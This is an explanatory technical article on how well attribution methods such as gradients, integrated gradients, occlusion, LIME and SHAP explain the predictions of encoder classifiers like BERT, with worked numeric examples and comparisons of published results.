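# Explaining encoder-based language models: how well standard explainability techniques perform

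## What encoder models compute and what an explanation of them claims

Encoder language models are neural networks that turn a text into vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. A small output layer then uses these vectors to predict a label such as "positive" or "spam". The best known encoder is BERT, which Google researchers introduced in 2018; RoBERTa and DeBERTa are later models of the same general design. In an encoder, the vector for a word depends on the words both before and after it, whereas in a decoder such as GPT it doesn't depend on later words.

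An encoder used as a classifier outputs a label and a probability but no reason for either. Explainability methods are meant to supply the reason afterwards, usually by scoring how much each word contributed to the prediction. Different methods often give quite different scores for the same prediction, and much of the research on them is about which scores, if any, describe what the model did.

### From a sentence to a probability

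Suppose a BERT model trained to sort film reviews into positive and negative receives the review "not a dull moment". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) used a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens in *BERT*, so a common word is one token and a rare surname may be split into several. The tokenizer also adds a classification token, written [CLS], at the front and a separator at the end, so the four-word review becomes six tokens.

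Each token then gets an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers in the smaller of the two original BERT models. The embedding is the sum of three learned vectors, which represent the token, its position, and whether it belongs to the first or second sentence of the input. Several explanation methods start from these vectors because one can take a derivative with respect to a vector but not a word.

The six vectors pass through twelve layers. Each layer begins with self-attention, the step in which information moves between tokens. Self-attention runs in twelve parallel "heads", and each head computes three shorter vectors for every token: a query *q*, a key *k* and a value *v*, of 64 numbers each. The weight that token *j* gets when the head updates token *i* is

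weight(i, j) = exp(q_i · k_j / 8) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / 8)

where 8 is the square root of 64 and the sum runs over all six tokens. The weights for one token are positive and add up to one, and the head's output for token *i* is the average of all the value vectors under those weights. If some head gives "not" a large weight when it updates "dull", the vector at the position of "dull" will from then on carry something of the negation.

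The layer combines the twelve outputs into one vector of 768 numbers and adds it to the vector that came in. This addition, called the residual connection, lets the earlier signal pass through alongside the new one. Layer normalization then rescales the sum to a standard mean and spread. After that, a small feed-forward network processes each position separately, with its own residual connection and normalization.

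This mixing makes the model hard to explain. After one layer, the vector at the position of "dull" already depends on all six tokens, and eleven more layers follow. The output layer takes only the final vector at the [CLS] position, so the words affect the prediction only through the information the layers have moved there. The output layer multiplies that vector by a matrix with one row per class to produce one raw score, or logit, per class.

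With two classes, the probability depends only on the difference between the logits. If the logits are 2.1 for "positive" and −1.3 for "negative", the difference is 3.4 and the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^−3.4), or about 0.97. Increasing the difference by two would raise the probability by less than 0.03, but the same increase from a difference of zero would raise it from 0.50 to 0.88. A word can therefore change the logit a lot while barely changing the probability, so anyone computing an explanation has to choose which of the two to explain.

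This version of the model learns its 110 million parameters in two rounds of training. In the first round, pre-training, it learns to predict hidden words in books and Wikipedia articles. Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the token positions at random, then put a special [MASK] token at 80% of those positions, put a random token at 10%, and left the remaining 10% unchanged. They also trained the model to tell whether one sentence followed another. In the second round, fine-tuning, a developer adds the output layer and trains all the parameters further on labelled examples.

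Fine-tuning takes little compute. Devlin and colleagues could reproduce any of their results in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's machine-learning processors. The smaller model reached 93.5% accuracy on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences with 67,000 training examples. Fine-tuning often needs far less data than that, typically a few thousand examples according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

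The [MASK] token appears in pre-training but not in fine-tuning, and Devlin and colleagues left some of the chosen words in place to reduce this mismatch. Some explanation methods replace words with [MASK] and record how the classifier's output changes, so they run the classifier on a kind of input that was absent from its fine-tuning.

### Where encoders are at work

Encoders do a lot of the routine work, though large generative models get the attention. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) covers the accounts behind about 80% of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. Text encoders made up more than 45% of those accounts' downloads in October 2025, and text decoders 9.5%. BERT accounted for 64% of Google's downloads, and RoBERTa for nearly half of Meta's. Downloads are a rough measure because they leave out models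 that people reach through a company's paid interface, which is how most people use the large generative ones. Friedman found the same pattern in *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, a post in a personal newsletter. Only one of the ten most downloaded repositories was tagged for text generation.

Search is probably the largest use of encoders. An encoder turns queries and documents into vectors, and a search system returns the documents whose vectors lie closest to the query's. Warner, Chaffin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* that many chatbots draw on passages found this way for their answers. They say encoders are also used to classify documents, pick out names, detect toxic prompts before a chatbot replies, and route requests inside systems of AI agents. They were surprised to find that many of these pipelines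 still ran on the original BERT.

ModernBERT, designed to replace older encoders such as BERT, keeps their basic scheme but accepts 8,192 tokens, where they usually stop at 512. Every third layer lets each token draw on the whole input, while the other layers limit it to a window of 128 tokens. The model encodes each token's position in the attention step instead of the input embedding. Others have since adapted the design to particular fields. For example, *Clinical ModernBERT* (2025) continues the training on biomedical papers, clinical notes and medical ontologies, for uses such as searching and classifying clinical text.

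A classifier built on an encoder, such as a toxicity filter or a classifier of clinical notes, outputs a few numbers, so any explanation of its decision has to come from a separate procedure. A developer can ask a generative model to write out its reasoning, though that account may not be reliable. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts explanation methods by architecture and reflects this difference. It lists prompting for step-by-step reasoning under decoders, while its encoder methods all either examine the model from outside or look at its internal vectors and attention weights.

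### Four explanations of one prediction

A post-hoc explanation is computed for a model that is already trained, without changing the model. Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2024), in *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, contrast it with the built-in explanation of a model designed to produce a reason together with its prediction. The usual post-hoc explanation of a text classifier is a list of attribution scores, each a number given to one input token for its part in one prediction. Software often displays the scores as a heat map, with high-scoring words in strong colours.

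*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) studies how well such scores reveal flaws planted in a model. It opens with a heat map comparing the scores from four common methods for one BERT prediction on one SST-2 sentence. The gradient norm, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a token's embedding, gave the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence. The closely related gradient times input gave it the lowest. Integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from an empty input to the real one, put it in the middle.

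The fourth method was LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour on many partly masked copies of the sentence. LIME ranks "eastwood" lowest in the final version of the paper, highest in an earlier version, and in the middle in the blog post *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Filippova and Ebert, 2022). LIME draws its masked copies at random, and the blog post shows that changing only the token used for masking can visibly change the result for the same input. The variation is therefore less surprising than it looks, though not reassuring.

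The disagreement is a practical problem. A developer may suspect that the classifier has learned to associate particular names with good or bad reviews. This would be a shortcut, meaning a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but should not determine it. The gradient norm supports the suspicion, gradient times input seems to count against it, and integrated gradients is inconclusive.

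Some of the disagreement may come from definitions. The gradient norm is never negative, so it measures how strongly the output responds to a token but not in which direction. Gradient times input has a sign, so a token at the bottom of its ranking can be one that pushes strongly against the predicted class. Two such methods could both be right about "eastwood" and still rank it at opposite ends. But as Bastings and colleagues observe, most of these methods are described as identifying the features most relevant to the prediction, and a developer who relies on that description has no way to choose among them.

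### Faithful, plausible, or both

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, and most later work has adopted the distinction. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model did to reach its prediction, while plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other, so picking the heat map that looks most sensible does not establish which one is most faithful.

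Suppose a housing association uses a fine-tuned BERT to flag urgent messages from tenants. In its training data, nearly all the urgent messages came through an online form that added the line "sent via portal", and the model learned to rely on the word "portal". A tenant writes, "The boiler is leaking and we have a baby. Sent via portal." The model outputs "urgent" with a probability of 0.96, and an explanation tool highlights "leaking" and "baby". Staff would find this explanation plausible, but removing those two words would only lower the probability to 0.95, while removing "portal" would lower it to 0.20.

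The highlights are plausible but unfaithful. They also do harm by giving the staff a reason to trust the model where it is broken. The next tenant with a leak may telephone, and the clerk's typed note won't include the line containing "portal". A second tool that highlighted "portal" would be faithful, but most of the staff would mistake that highlight for a bug.

Lyu and colleagues note that when an explanation looks odd, either the model works in an odd way or the explanation misdescribes it, and readers can't tell which from the heat map alone. They also describe two extremes. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. An explanation made by asking people which words they would go by would be perfectly plausible, but it would have nothing to do with the model.

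Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge believes shows how the model reached that prediction. In that case, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome. They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also expect no method to be faithful on every input, because explanations lose information by simplifying the model. They would therefore rather ask how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and inputs.

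### What a score leaves open

Jacovi and Goldberg treat a heat map as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more than others to the model's decision. They point out that using one also assumes that the parts contribute independently, an assumption they do not endorse. The phrase "not a dull moment" in a film review shows why the assumption is a problem. "Dull" is negative on its own, but here it is part of the praise. Its score could defensibly be negative if it describes the word by itself, or positive if it describes the word's effect in this sentence. A single number per token cannot express that the effect of "dull" depends on "not". Bastings and colleagues acknowledge that the scores they test reveal neither the model's logic nor the interactions between its inputs.

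The main families of methods differ in how they score tokens. Gradient methods use the derivative of the model's output with respect to each token's embedding. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP hide tokens and compute scores from the changes in the output. Attention-based methods use the attention weights themselves as scores. Relevance propagation, which Lyu and colleagues group with the gradient methods, distributes the output backwards, layer by layer, to the input tokens.

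Surveys often list probing with these methods, but it answers a different question. A researcher trains a small classifier on the model's internal vectors to find out what information they contain, which may well include information the model never uses for the prediction being explained. A last family of methods addresses the original question but scores pairs of tokens, concepts that people can name, or features found inside the model instead of single tokens. Some of these methods could give "not" and "dull" a joint score.

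## Gradient methods

Gradient methods compute attribution scores from the derivative of a model's output with respect to its input. The software that trains neural networks already computes the derivative of the error with respect to every parameter, and it can compute this derivative just as easily. Gradient methods need access to the model's internals, and the simplest ones take little more computation than the prediction itself.

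### From a gradient to a score

Let f be the logit for "positive" and x_i the embedding of token i. A forward pass through the model computes f. A backward pass then computes the gradient for every token at once:

g_i = ∂f / ∂x_i

Each number in g_i is the rate at which the logit changes as the matching coordinate of the embedding increases. With 768 coordinates per token, the six tokens of "not a dull moment" produce 6 × 768 numbers, but a heat map needs one score per token. A rule called the reduction turns each token's gradient vector into that score. Bastings and colleagues found several reductions in the literature, including the mean, the L2 norm (the vector's length) and the dot product with the embedding.

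The choice can decide whether a token looks important at all. Suppose embeddings had only four coordinates, and a token with the embedding (1, 1, 0, 0) received the gradient (3, −3, 0, 0). The three reductions give

- mean: (3 − 3 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 0
- dot product: 3 × 1 + (−3) × 1 + 0 + 0 = 0
- L2 norm: √(9 + 9 + 0 + 0) = 4.24

The norm is the fastest rate at which the logit can change as the embedding moves. Here the logit changes fastest along (1, −1, 0, 0), and it is quite sensitive to movement in that direction. The dot product describes the effect of scaling the embedding, which here changes the first two coordinates equally, so their effects cancel. The mean corresponds to raising all the coordinates by the same amount. That direction has no particular meaning in an embedding space, so the mean is hard to justify. It also did badly when Bastings and colleagues tested it on BERT with planted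 shortcuts, while the L2 norm was almost always right.

Gradient times input is the version that uses the dot product:

score_i = g_i · x_i

In a linear model, gradient × input is the coefficient multiplied by the feature's value, which is exactly what the feature adds to the output. In a deep network, it only estimates how much the logit would fall if a vector of zeros replaced the embedding. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the embedding shrinks to zero.

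### Grad-CAM on tokens

Grad-CAM comes from image classification, where it scores regions of a picture using the activations of a late layer. A text version can use the token vectors at some layer of the encoder instead. Let h_ik be coordinate k of the vector at position i, and let n be the number of tokens. The method averages each coordinate's gradient over all positions and uses the averages as weights:

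w_k = (1/n) Σ_i ∂f / ∂h_ik

score_i = max(0, Σ_k w_k h_ik)

If token vectors have two coordinates, weighted 0.5 and −0.2, the vector (2, 1) scores 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. The vector (−1, 2) scores −0.5 − 0.4 = −0.9, which the method sets to 0, so the heat map doesn't show evidence against the class.

Choosing a layer for Grad-CAM is difficult because the layers mix information between tokens, so a score from a late layer describes a position more than the word there. The problem is worse at the final layer, where a BERT classifier uses only the [CLS] vector. The gradient is then zero at every other position and the weights come from [CLS] alone, so Grad-CAM can give a high score to a token whose final vector has no effect on the prediction. Other text versions apply the method to attention weights, so two tools labeled "Grad-CAM" may compute different things.

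### Saturation and integrated gradients

All the scores so far use the gradient at the actual input, and that gradient can be zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this problem, known as saturation, with the function

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

A function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat has a gradient of 0 at x = 2. Gradient times input is therefore also 0, even though x is the only input and the output would be 0 if x were 0. A sentiment classifier may behave similarly on a review full of praise, where a small change to any one word barely affects the output.

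Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced as a remedy, averages the gradient over a path. The user picks a baseline input b that stands for missing information and places m evenly spaced points on the straight line from b to the real input x. The model runs forward and backward at each point, and the score of token i is

score_i = (x_i − b_i) · (1/m) Σ_k ∂f/∂x_i at the point b + (k/m)(x − b)

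where k runs from 1 to m. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, the distance from the baseline is 2, and the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A finite number of steps gives an approximation. Five steps put points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0, of which two have a gradient of 1, so the score is 2 × 2/5 = 0.8. With 51 steps it is 0.98.

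It is no accident that the exact score equals the whole change in the output. Write F(α) for the model's output at the point b + α(x − b), so that F(0) is the output at the baseline and F(1) the output at the real input. By the chain rule,

dF/dα = Σ_i (x_i − b_i) · ∂f/∂x_i

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives F(1) − F(0), and integrating the right side gives the sum of all the tokens' exact scores. The exact scores therefore add up to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness. Users can compare the sum of the computed scores with this difference, and a large gap means that m is too small.

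Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the tokens. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3, with a baseline of zeros. Integrated gradients attributes the entire output of 1 to x₁, since x₁ is the smaller number all along the path. Another method, which averages over the orders in which the two inputs could change, attributes half to each. Both results satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is "somewhat subjective". In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) cite a proof that no attribution method can meet even a small set of reasonable requirements at once.

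| Method | Gradient with respect to | Sign of the score | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | token embeddings | never negative | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Gradient times input | token embeddings | positive or negative | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Grad-CAM | token vectors at a chosen layer | never negative | 1 forward, 1 backward |
| Integrated gradients | token embeddings at m points | positive or negative | m forward, m backward |

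### What counts as no text

A black image is a natural baseline for a picture, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a vector of zeros for every token, arguing that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a zero vector represents a word of no importance. Their text models were older designs, and the recommendation seems to transfer poorly to BERT. Bastings and colleagues got the same precision on BERT from integrated gradients with a zero baseline as from gradient times input, whether they used 100 steps or 1,000.

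*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) points out that the two methods are identical by definition when there is only one step. They still match after 1,000 steps, probably because BERT normalizes each token's embedding before the first layer. Normalization largely undoes any shrinking, so the model receives nearly the same input along almost the whole path from zero.

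The alternatives are special tokens. Developers still use the padding token [PAD], which fills up short inputs, as a baseline. *BiPETE* (2025), for example, does so with a transformer encoder that predicts alcohol and substance use disorders from health records. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, prefers [MASK]. He argues that [PAD] is untrained and might lie close to a meaningful word, whereas pre-training has taught the model to treat [MASK] as a stand-in for any word. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured a model's output on inputs containing only the baseline token. With 100-token inputs, the output was 0.07 for [MASK] and 1.12 for [PAD]. By completeness, if the output for a real review is 3.4, the scores add up to 3.33 with the [MASK] baseline and 2.28 with [PAD].

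A baseline with an output near zero is sensible when the output is a logit, but it can mislead when the output is a probability. If a two-class model gives "positive" a probability of zero, it gives "negative" a probability of one, so the baseline is not neutral. *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* (2026) instead requires a baseline at which "relevant" and "not relevant" are equally probable.

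*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes a good case for using [MASK] as the baseline in a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position. [MASK] is a less natural choice for BERT. It fills only about 12% of positions in BERT's pre-training, so a sentence made entirely of [MASK] tokens is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on.

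### Logits, probabilities and steps

The user also has to decide which output to differentiate. In a two-class model that assigns probability p to a class, the gradient of that probability is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. For the plain gradient and gradient times input, this factor is the same for every token, so it doesn't change their ranking.

Integrated gradients combines many points, and the factor varies between them. It is 0.25 where the model is undecided but only 0.03 where the logits differ by 3.4, so the probability version gives far more weight to the part of the path where the model is undecided. Consistent with this, Bastings and colleagues found that the choice between logits and probabilities made a real difference only for integrated gradients. With a [MASK] baseline, the logit version located planted tokens more precisely in all nine of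 their BERT settings. Probabilities are still used, for example in *DBR* (2025), which integrates the gradients of the predicted probability to find the shortcut words that a model relies on.

The number of steps matters less than the path, since a more accurate integral is of little use if the path is poor. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the correct total, though a translation model needed up to 1,000. In Enguehard's experiments with BERT on SST-2, going from 50 steps to 250 reduced the gap in the total from 0.304 to 0.055 but hardly improved results on a deletion test, which removes high-scored words and measures how the prediction changes.

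### A path that meets no words

Integrated gradients moves the embeddings of all the words at once along a path from [MASK] to the real words. Halfway along, the vector for "dull" belongs to no token, and neither do the vectors for the other words. The model's training does not determine how it should respond to such input, yet the gradients there count as much as those near the real sentence. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) compares heat maps with and without the path for large generative models and concludes that these out-of-distribution inputs distort the scores. The comparison does not cover encoders, but an encoder's path has the same weakness.

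Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, tried to keep the path close to real words. Their method starts at the word's embedding and picks an anchor from its nearest neighbours in the vocabulary. It then creates the next point on the path by adjusting the anchor's coordinates so that each lies between the word's value and the baseline's. The search continues from the anchor.

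They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on three sets of film reviews, and report that their method beat the other gradient methods in eight of the nine settings. One measure was comprehensiveness, the fall in the predicted probability after removing the top-scored 20% of words, where a larger fall is better. For BERT on SST-2, their method scored 0.292 and plain integrated gradients scored 0.237. For RoBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, one of the eight reported wins, their method was level at best, with 0.148 against 0.149.

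A control experiment in the same paper casts doubt on the explanation for these gains. Sanyal and Ren also ran the method with anchors drawn at random from the entire vocabulary. For DistilBERT, this kept about nine-tenths of the improvement on the IMDB reviews and two-thirds on Rotten Tomatoes, as measured by the change in log-probability after masking the top words. Since random anchors produced most of the improvement, passing near words that resemble the original can't be the main reason for it.

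Sanyal and Ren used [PAD] as the baseline throughout. Enguehard repeated the comparison with both baselines and found that changing the baseline did more than changing the path. His comprehensiveness figures for SST-2 are

| Method and baseline | DistilBERT | RoBERTa | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, [PAD] | 0.251 | 0.227 | 0.235 |
| Discretized, [PAD] | 0.310 | 0.249 | 0.292 |
| Integrated gradients, [MASK] | 0.445 | 0.405 | 0.345 |
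| Discretized, [MASK] | 0.384 | 0.263 | 0.287 |

With [MASK], plain integrated gradients beat the discretized version on 26 of the 27 results across the models, datasets and measures tested. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) does not test the discretized method on RoBERTa because it brings no consistent improvement there.

The same problem affects the uniform variant by Sinha Roy and Kundu. It first places evenly spaced points on the straight line, then moves each one to a nearby real word. For DistilBERT on SST-2, comprehensiveness rose to 0.389, from 0.301 for the discretized method and 0.248 for plain integrated gradients. But Sinha Roy and Kundu also switched to [MASK], while their figures for plain integrated gradients match those Sanyal and Ren obtained with [PAD]. Enguehard's plain integrated gradients with [MASK] reached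 0.445 on the same task, and also scored higher than the uniform variant in the other five combinations of model and film-review dataset that the two papers share. Comparisons between papers are rough, but these results give little sign that the new path helps.

The word-based paths also weaken the completeness check. Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median error in the total of 26% for their own method with BERT on SST-2, and 44% for the discretized method. Both are far above the 5% that Sundararajan and colleagues recommended. For DistilBERT, they report an error of 33% for the discretized method, whereas Sanyal and Ren reported less than 4%, so the two teams may have calculated the percentage differently.

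More recent fixes have mostly come from work on images. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) replaces the straight line with a curve that avoids backtracking in the model's output, and illustrates the benefit with photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) uses a path that restores the broadest components of the input first and the finer ones later, and also tests it on text. The strict form of the method scored worse than plain integrated gradients in three of four settings with BERT and DistilBERT. The exception was the larger BERT model on IMDB, where gradient times input beat both. The paper acknowledges that the components of an embedding matrix don't generally run from coarse to fine meaning, and presents the method as mainly for images.

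*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) keeps the straight-line path but averages over baselines drawn from points along it. This is equivalent to giving gradients more weight the closer they lie to the real input. That may be useful for text, where the points near the real sentence are the most trustworthy. However, the method loses completeness, because the scores no longer add up to the full difference in output from the original baseline.

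### One word at a time

Enguehard proposed sequential integrated gradients so that the model never receives a sentence with more than one unnatural token. The method moves one word along a straight line from [MASK] to its real embedding, leaves the other words in place, and repeats this for each word. Comprehensiveness rose from 0.345 to 0.392 for BERT on SST-2 and improved in seven of the nine settings. On BERT, the method is also much less sensitive to the choice of baseline, scoring 0.393 with [PAD].

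The amount of computation grows with the length of the text. SST-2 sentences average about 25 words, so explaining one prediction at 50 steps per word takes about 1,250 forward and 1,250 backward passes. Enguehard needed around five days to explain BERT's predictions for 2,000 IMDB reviews on a machine with one Nvidia T4 processor.

Most of that computation looks unnecessary. Enguehard shows that completeness holds for each word separately here, so a word's exact score is the output for the full sentence minus the output with [MASK] in that word's place. The method then divides all the scores by a common factor, which doesn't affect their order. The same difference can be computed exactly without gradients by replacing the word with [MASK] and running the model again, which takes 26 forward passes for a 25-word sentence. With enough steps, sequential integrated gradients therefore gives the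 same ranking as occlusion, the simplest of the methods that hide words. Enguehard did not include occlusion in his comparison.

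## Occlusion, LIME and SHAP

Occlusion, LIME and SHAP work by hiding words. They need only the model's outputs, so they also work on a classifier behind a paid interface, where an outsider can't compute gradients. Their drawback is the number of model calls they need.

A two-word review, "not bad", is enough to show how the three methods differ. Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities when [MASK] stands in for each hidden word:

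| Words left in place | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 |
| "not" | 0.4 |
| "bad" | 0.1 |
| both | 0.7 |

Below, v(S) is the model's output when only the words in the set S are in place.

### Occlusion

Occlusion hides one word at a time and records how far the output falls:

score_i = v(all words) − v(all words except i)

"Not" scores 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6, and "bad" scores 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3. A text of L tokens takes L + 1 model calls.

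Occlusion is easy to interpret because each score is the measured effect of one edit. But the scores here add up to 0.9, while the two words together raise the probability by only 0.2, from 0.5 to 0.7. The phrase's meaning depends on both words, so hiding either one removes the effect of the combination, and occlusion counts that effect twice. Redundant words cause the opposite error. If a review praises a film in five ways, hiding any one of them may barely change the output, and all five can score close to zero.

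### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME for any classifier, whatever its architecture. For a text, the method picks at random how many words to keep and which ones, and repeats this thousands of times. It runs the classifier on each masked copy, then fits a linear surrogate model to the outputs:

g(z) = w_0 + Σ_i w_i z_i

where z_i is 1 if word i is in place and 0 if it is hidden. The weights w_i are the attribution scores. The fit minimizes the weighted squared error

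Σ_z π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

where f(z) is the classifier's probability for the masked copy and D(z) is the copy's distance from the full text. Copies close to the original therefore count more. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues use the cosine distance. Between masks, it depends only on the share of words kept: 0 for the full text, 0.29 if half the words remain and 0.5 if a quarter remain. The kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. To keep the explanation short, a form of regression that drops weak features selects a fixed number of words, and a second fit sets their weights.

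The user chooses how many masked copies LIME makes. Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in a timing example. At that setting, LIME calls the model about 5,000 times whether the text has 20 tokens or 200, although the longer text has ten times as many weights to estimate.

In one example from the LIME paper, a classifier separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy. LIME's top words for one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier was a support vector machine, an older design than BERT, but people hope to find this kind of fault in encoders too.

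"Not bad" has only four possible masks. If all four count equally, the best linear fit is

g = 0.325 + 0.25 · z_not − 0.05 · z_bad

The linear surrogate predicts 0.325 for neither word, 0.575 for "not", 0.275 for "bad" and 0.525 for both. Every prediction misses the true value by 0.175, and the fit explains only 35% of the variance. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits and showing the result to the user. Without that figure, a user looking at a heat map of "not bad" could not see how poor the fit is.

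### Shapley values and KernelSHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. For a text, the method hides every word, restores the words one at a time, and credits each word with the resulting change in the model's output. This credit depends on the order in which the words are restored, so a word's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders.

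The words in "not bad" can be revealed in two orders. If "not" comes first, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.4, so "not" gets a credit of −0.1 and "bad" gets 0.7 − 0.4 = +0.3. If "bad" comes first, it gets 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 and "not" gets 0.7 − 0.1 = +0.6. The Shapley values are the averages, +0.25 for "not" and −0.05 for "bad". They add up to 0.2, the total change in output between hiding both words and showing both, as completeness requires.

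One can write the same average as a sum over the sets S of words that may already be in place when word i arrives:

φ_i = (1/L) Σ_S [v(S with i) − v(S)] / C(L − 1, |S|)

Here |S| is the number of words in S, and C(L − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size that leave out word i. An exact calculation needs the output for every possible set, which takes 2^L model calls. That is about a million calls for 20 tokens, which is only just feasible, and about 10^60 for 200 tokens.

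Software therefore estimates the values. One approach samples m orders at random and averages the credits. All orders share the fully hidden text and the full text, which need only one call each, so m orders take m(L − 1) + 2 calls.

KernelSHAP uses regression instead. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), the paper that introduced SHAP, shows that Shapley values are the solution to a LIME-style linear fit with a particular weight for each set:

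π(S) = (L − 1) / (C(L, |S|) · |S| · (L − |S|))

The weight is infinite for the empty set and the full set, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at both. For "not bad", this fixes the intercept at 0.5 and the sum of the slopes at 0.2. The two one-word versions have equal weight, and the best fit again has slopes of +0.25 and −0.05. It predicts 0.75 for "not" and 0.45 for "bad", each 0.35 too high. KernelSHAP and the equally weighted fit give the same scores here but distribute the errors differently. The scores match only because there are two words, and with three or more they generally differ.

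| Method | Model calls | 20 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | L + 1 | 21 | 201 |
| LIME, 5,000 masks | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^L | 1,048,576 | 1.6 × 10^60 |
| Shapley values, 25 sampled orders | 25(L − 1) + 2 | 477 | 4,977 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 2,000 + 2 | 2,002 | 2,002 |

The case for Shapley values over other linear scores is that, according to *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, they are the only additive scores with three properties: they add up to the right total, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. Palikhe and colleagues note that LIME guarantees none of the three. These properties don't guarantee accurate predictions of what the model does with masked text, so they are compatible with KernelSHAP's errors of 0.35.

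### Why "bad" changes sign

"Bad" raises the probability by 0.3 when "not" is present and lowers it by 0.4 when "not" is hidden. Occlusion measures only the first effect and gives "bad" a score of +0.3, while Shapley averages the two and gives it −0.05. Both calculations are correct, but a reader who sees −0.05 might conclude that "bad" hardly matters, when it has a large effect in either case.

The linear form loses the dependence between the words. There are four outputs to reproduce, but a linear surrogate for two words has only three numbers to adjust. Adding a fourth number, for the pair, gives

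v = 0.5 − 0.1 · z_not − 0.4 · z_bad + 0.7 · z_not · z_bad

which reproduces all four outputs exactly. The pair term of 0.7 is larger than either of the single-word terms, and it is the part that a linear surrogate can't express. Shapley divides it equally between the words, adding 0.35 to −0.1 and to −0.4. Occlusion gives each word the full 0.7.

### What the user has to choose

The user has to decide what stands for a missing word, as with the baseline in integrated gradients. The options include using [MASK] or [PAD], deleting the word, and averaging over several replacements. Sarpong and Commey consider this often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based methods. They distinguish replacements drawn without regard to the rest of the input from replacements that fit it. The two give the same values only if the features are independent, which words in a sentence are not. For instance,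 "bad" is far more likely to follow "not" than "the" is to follow "the".

A small change in the reference can reverse a score's sign. Suppose a different replacement token lowered the output for the fully hidden text from 0.5 to 0.3 and left the other three outputs alone. The Shapley value of "bad" would rise from −0.05 to +0.05, and that of "not" from 0.25 to 0.35. Occlusion never uses the fully hidden text, so its scores would stay the same. LIME and SHAP depend heavily on such inputs, which are out-of-distribution for most classifiers.

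LIME's kernel width can also decide the sign. If the fully hidden text counts as being at a distance of 1, fitting the four versions of "not bad" gives

| Kernel width σ | "not" | "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +0.57 | +0.27 |
| 1 | +0.35 | +0.05 |
| 2 | +0.27 | −0.03 |

A narrow kernel gives the fully hidden text almost no weight, so LIME's scores approach those of occlusion. A wide kernel weights all the versions almost equally, and the scores approach +0.25 and −0.05. A user who doesn't know the width can't tell which of the two questions the scores apply to. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), an early account of the link between LIME and Shapley values, likewise finds that replacing LIME's kernel with the Shapley one significantly changes how non-linear effects are divided among the features.

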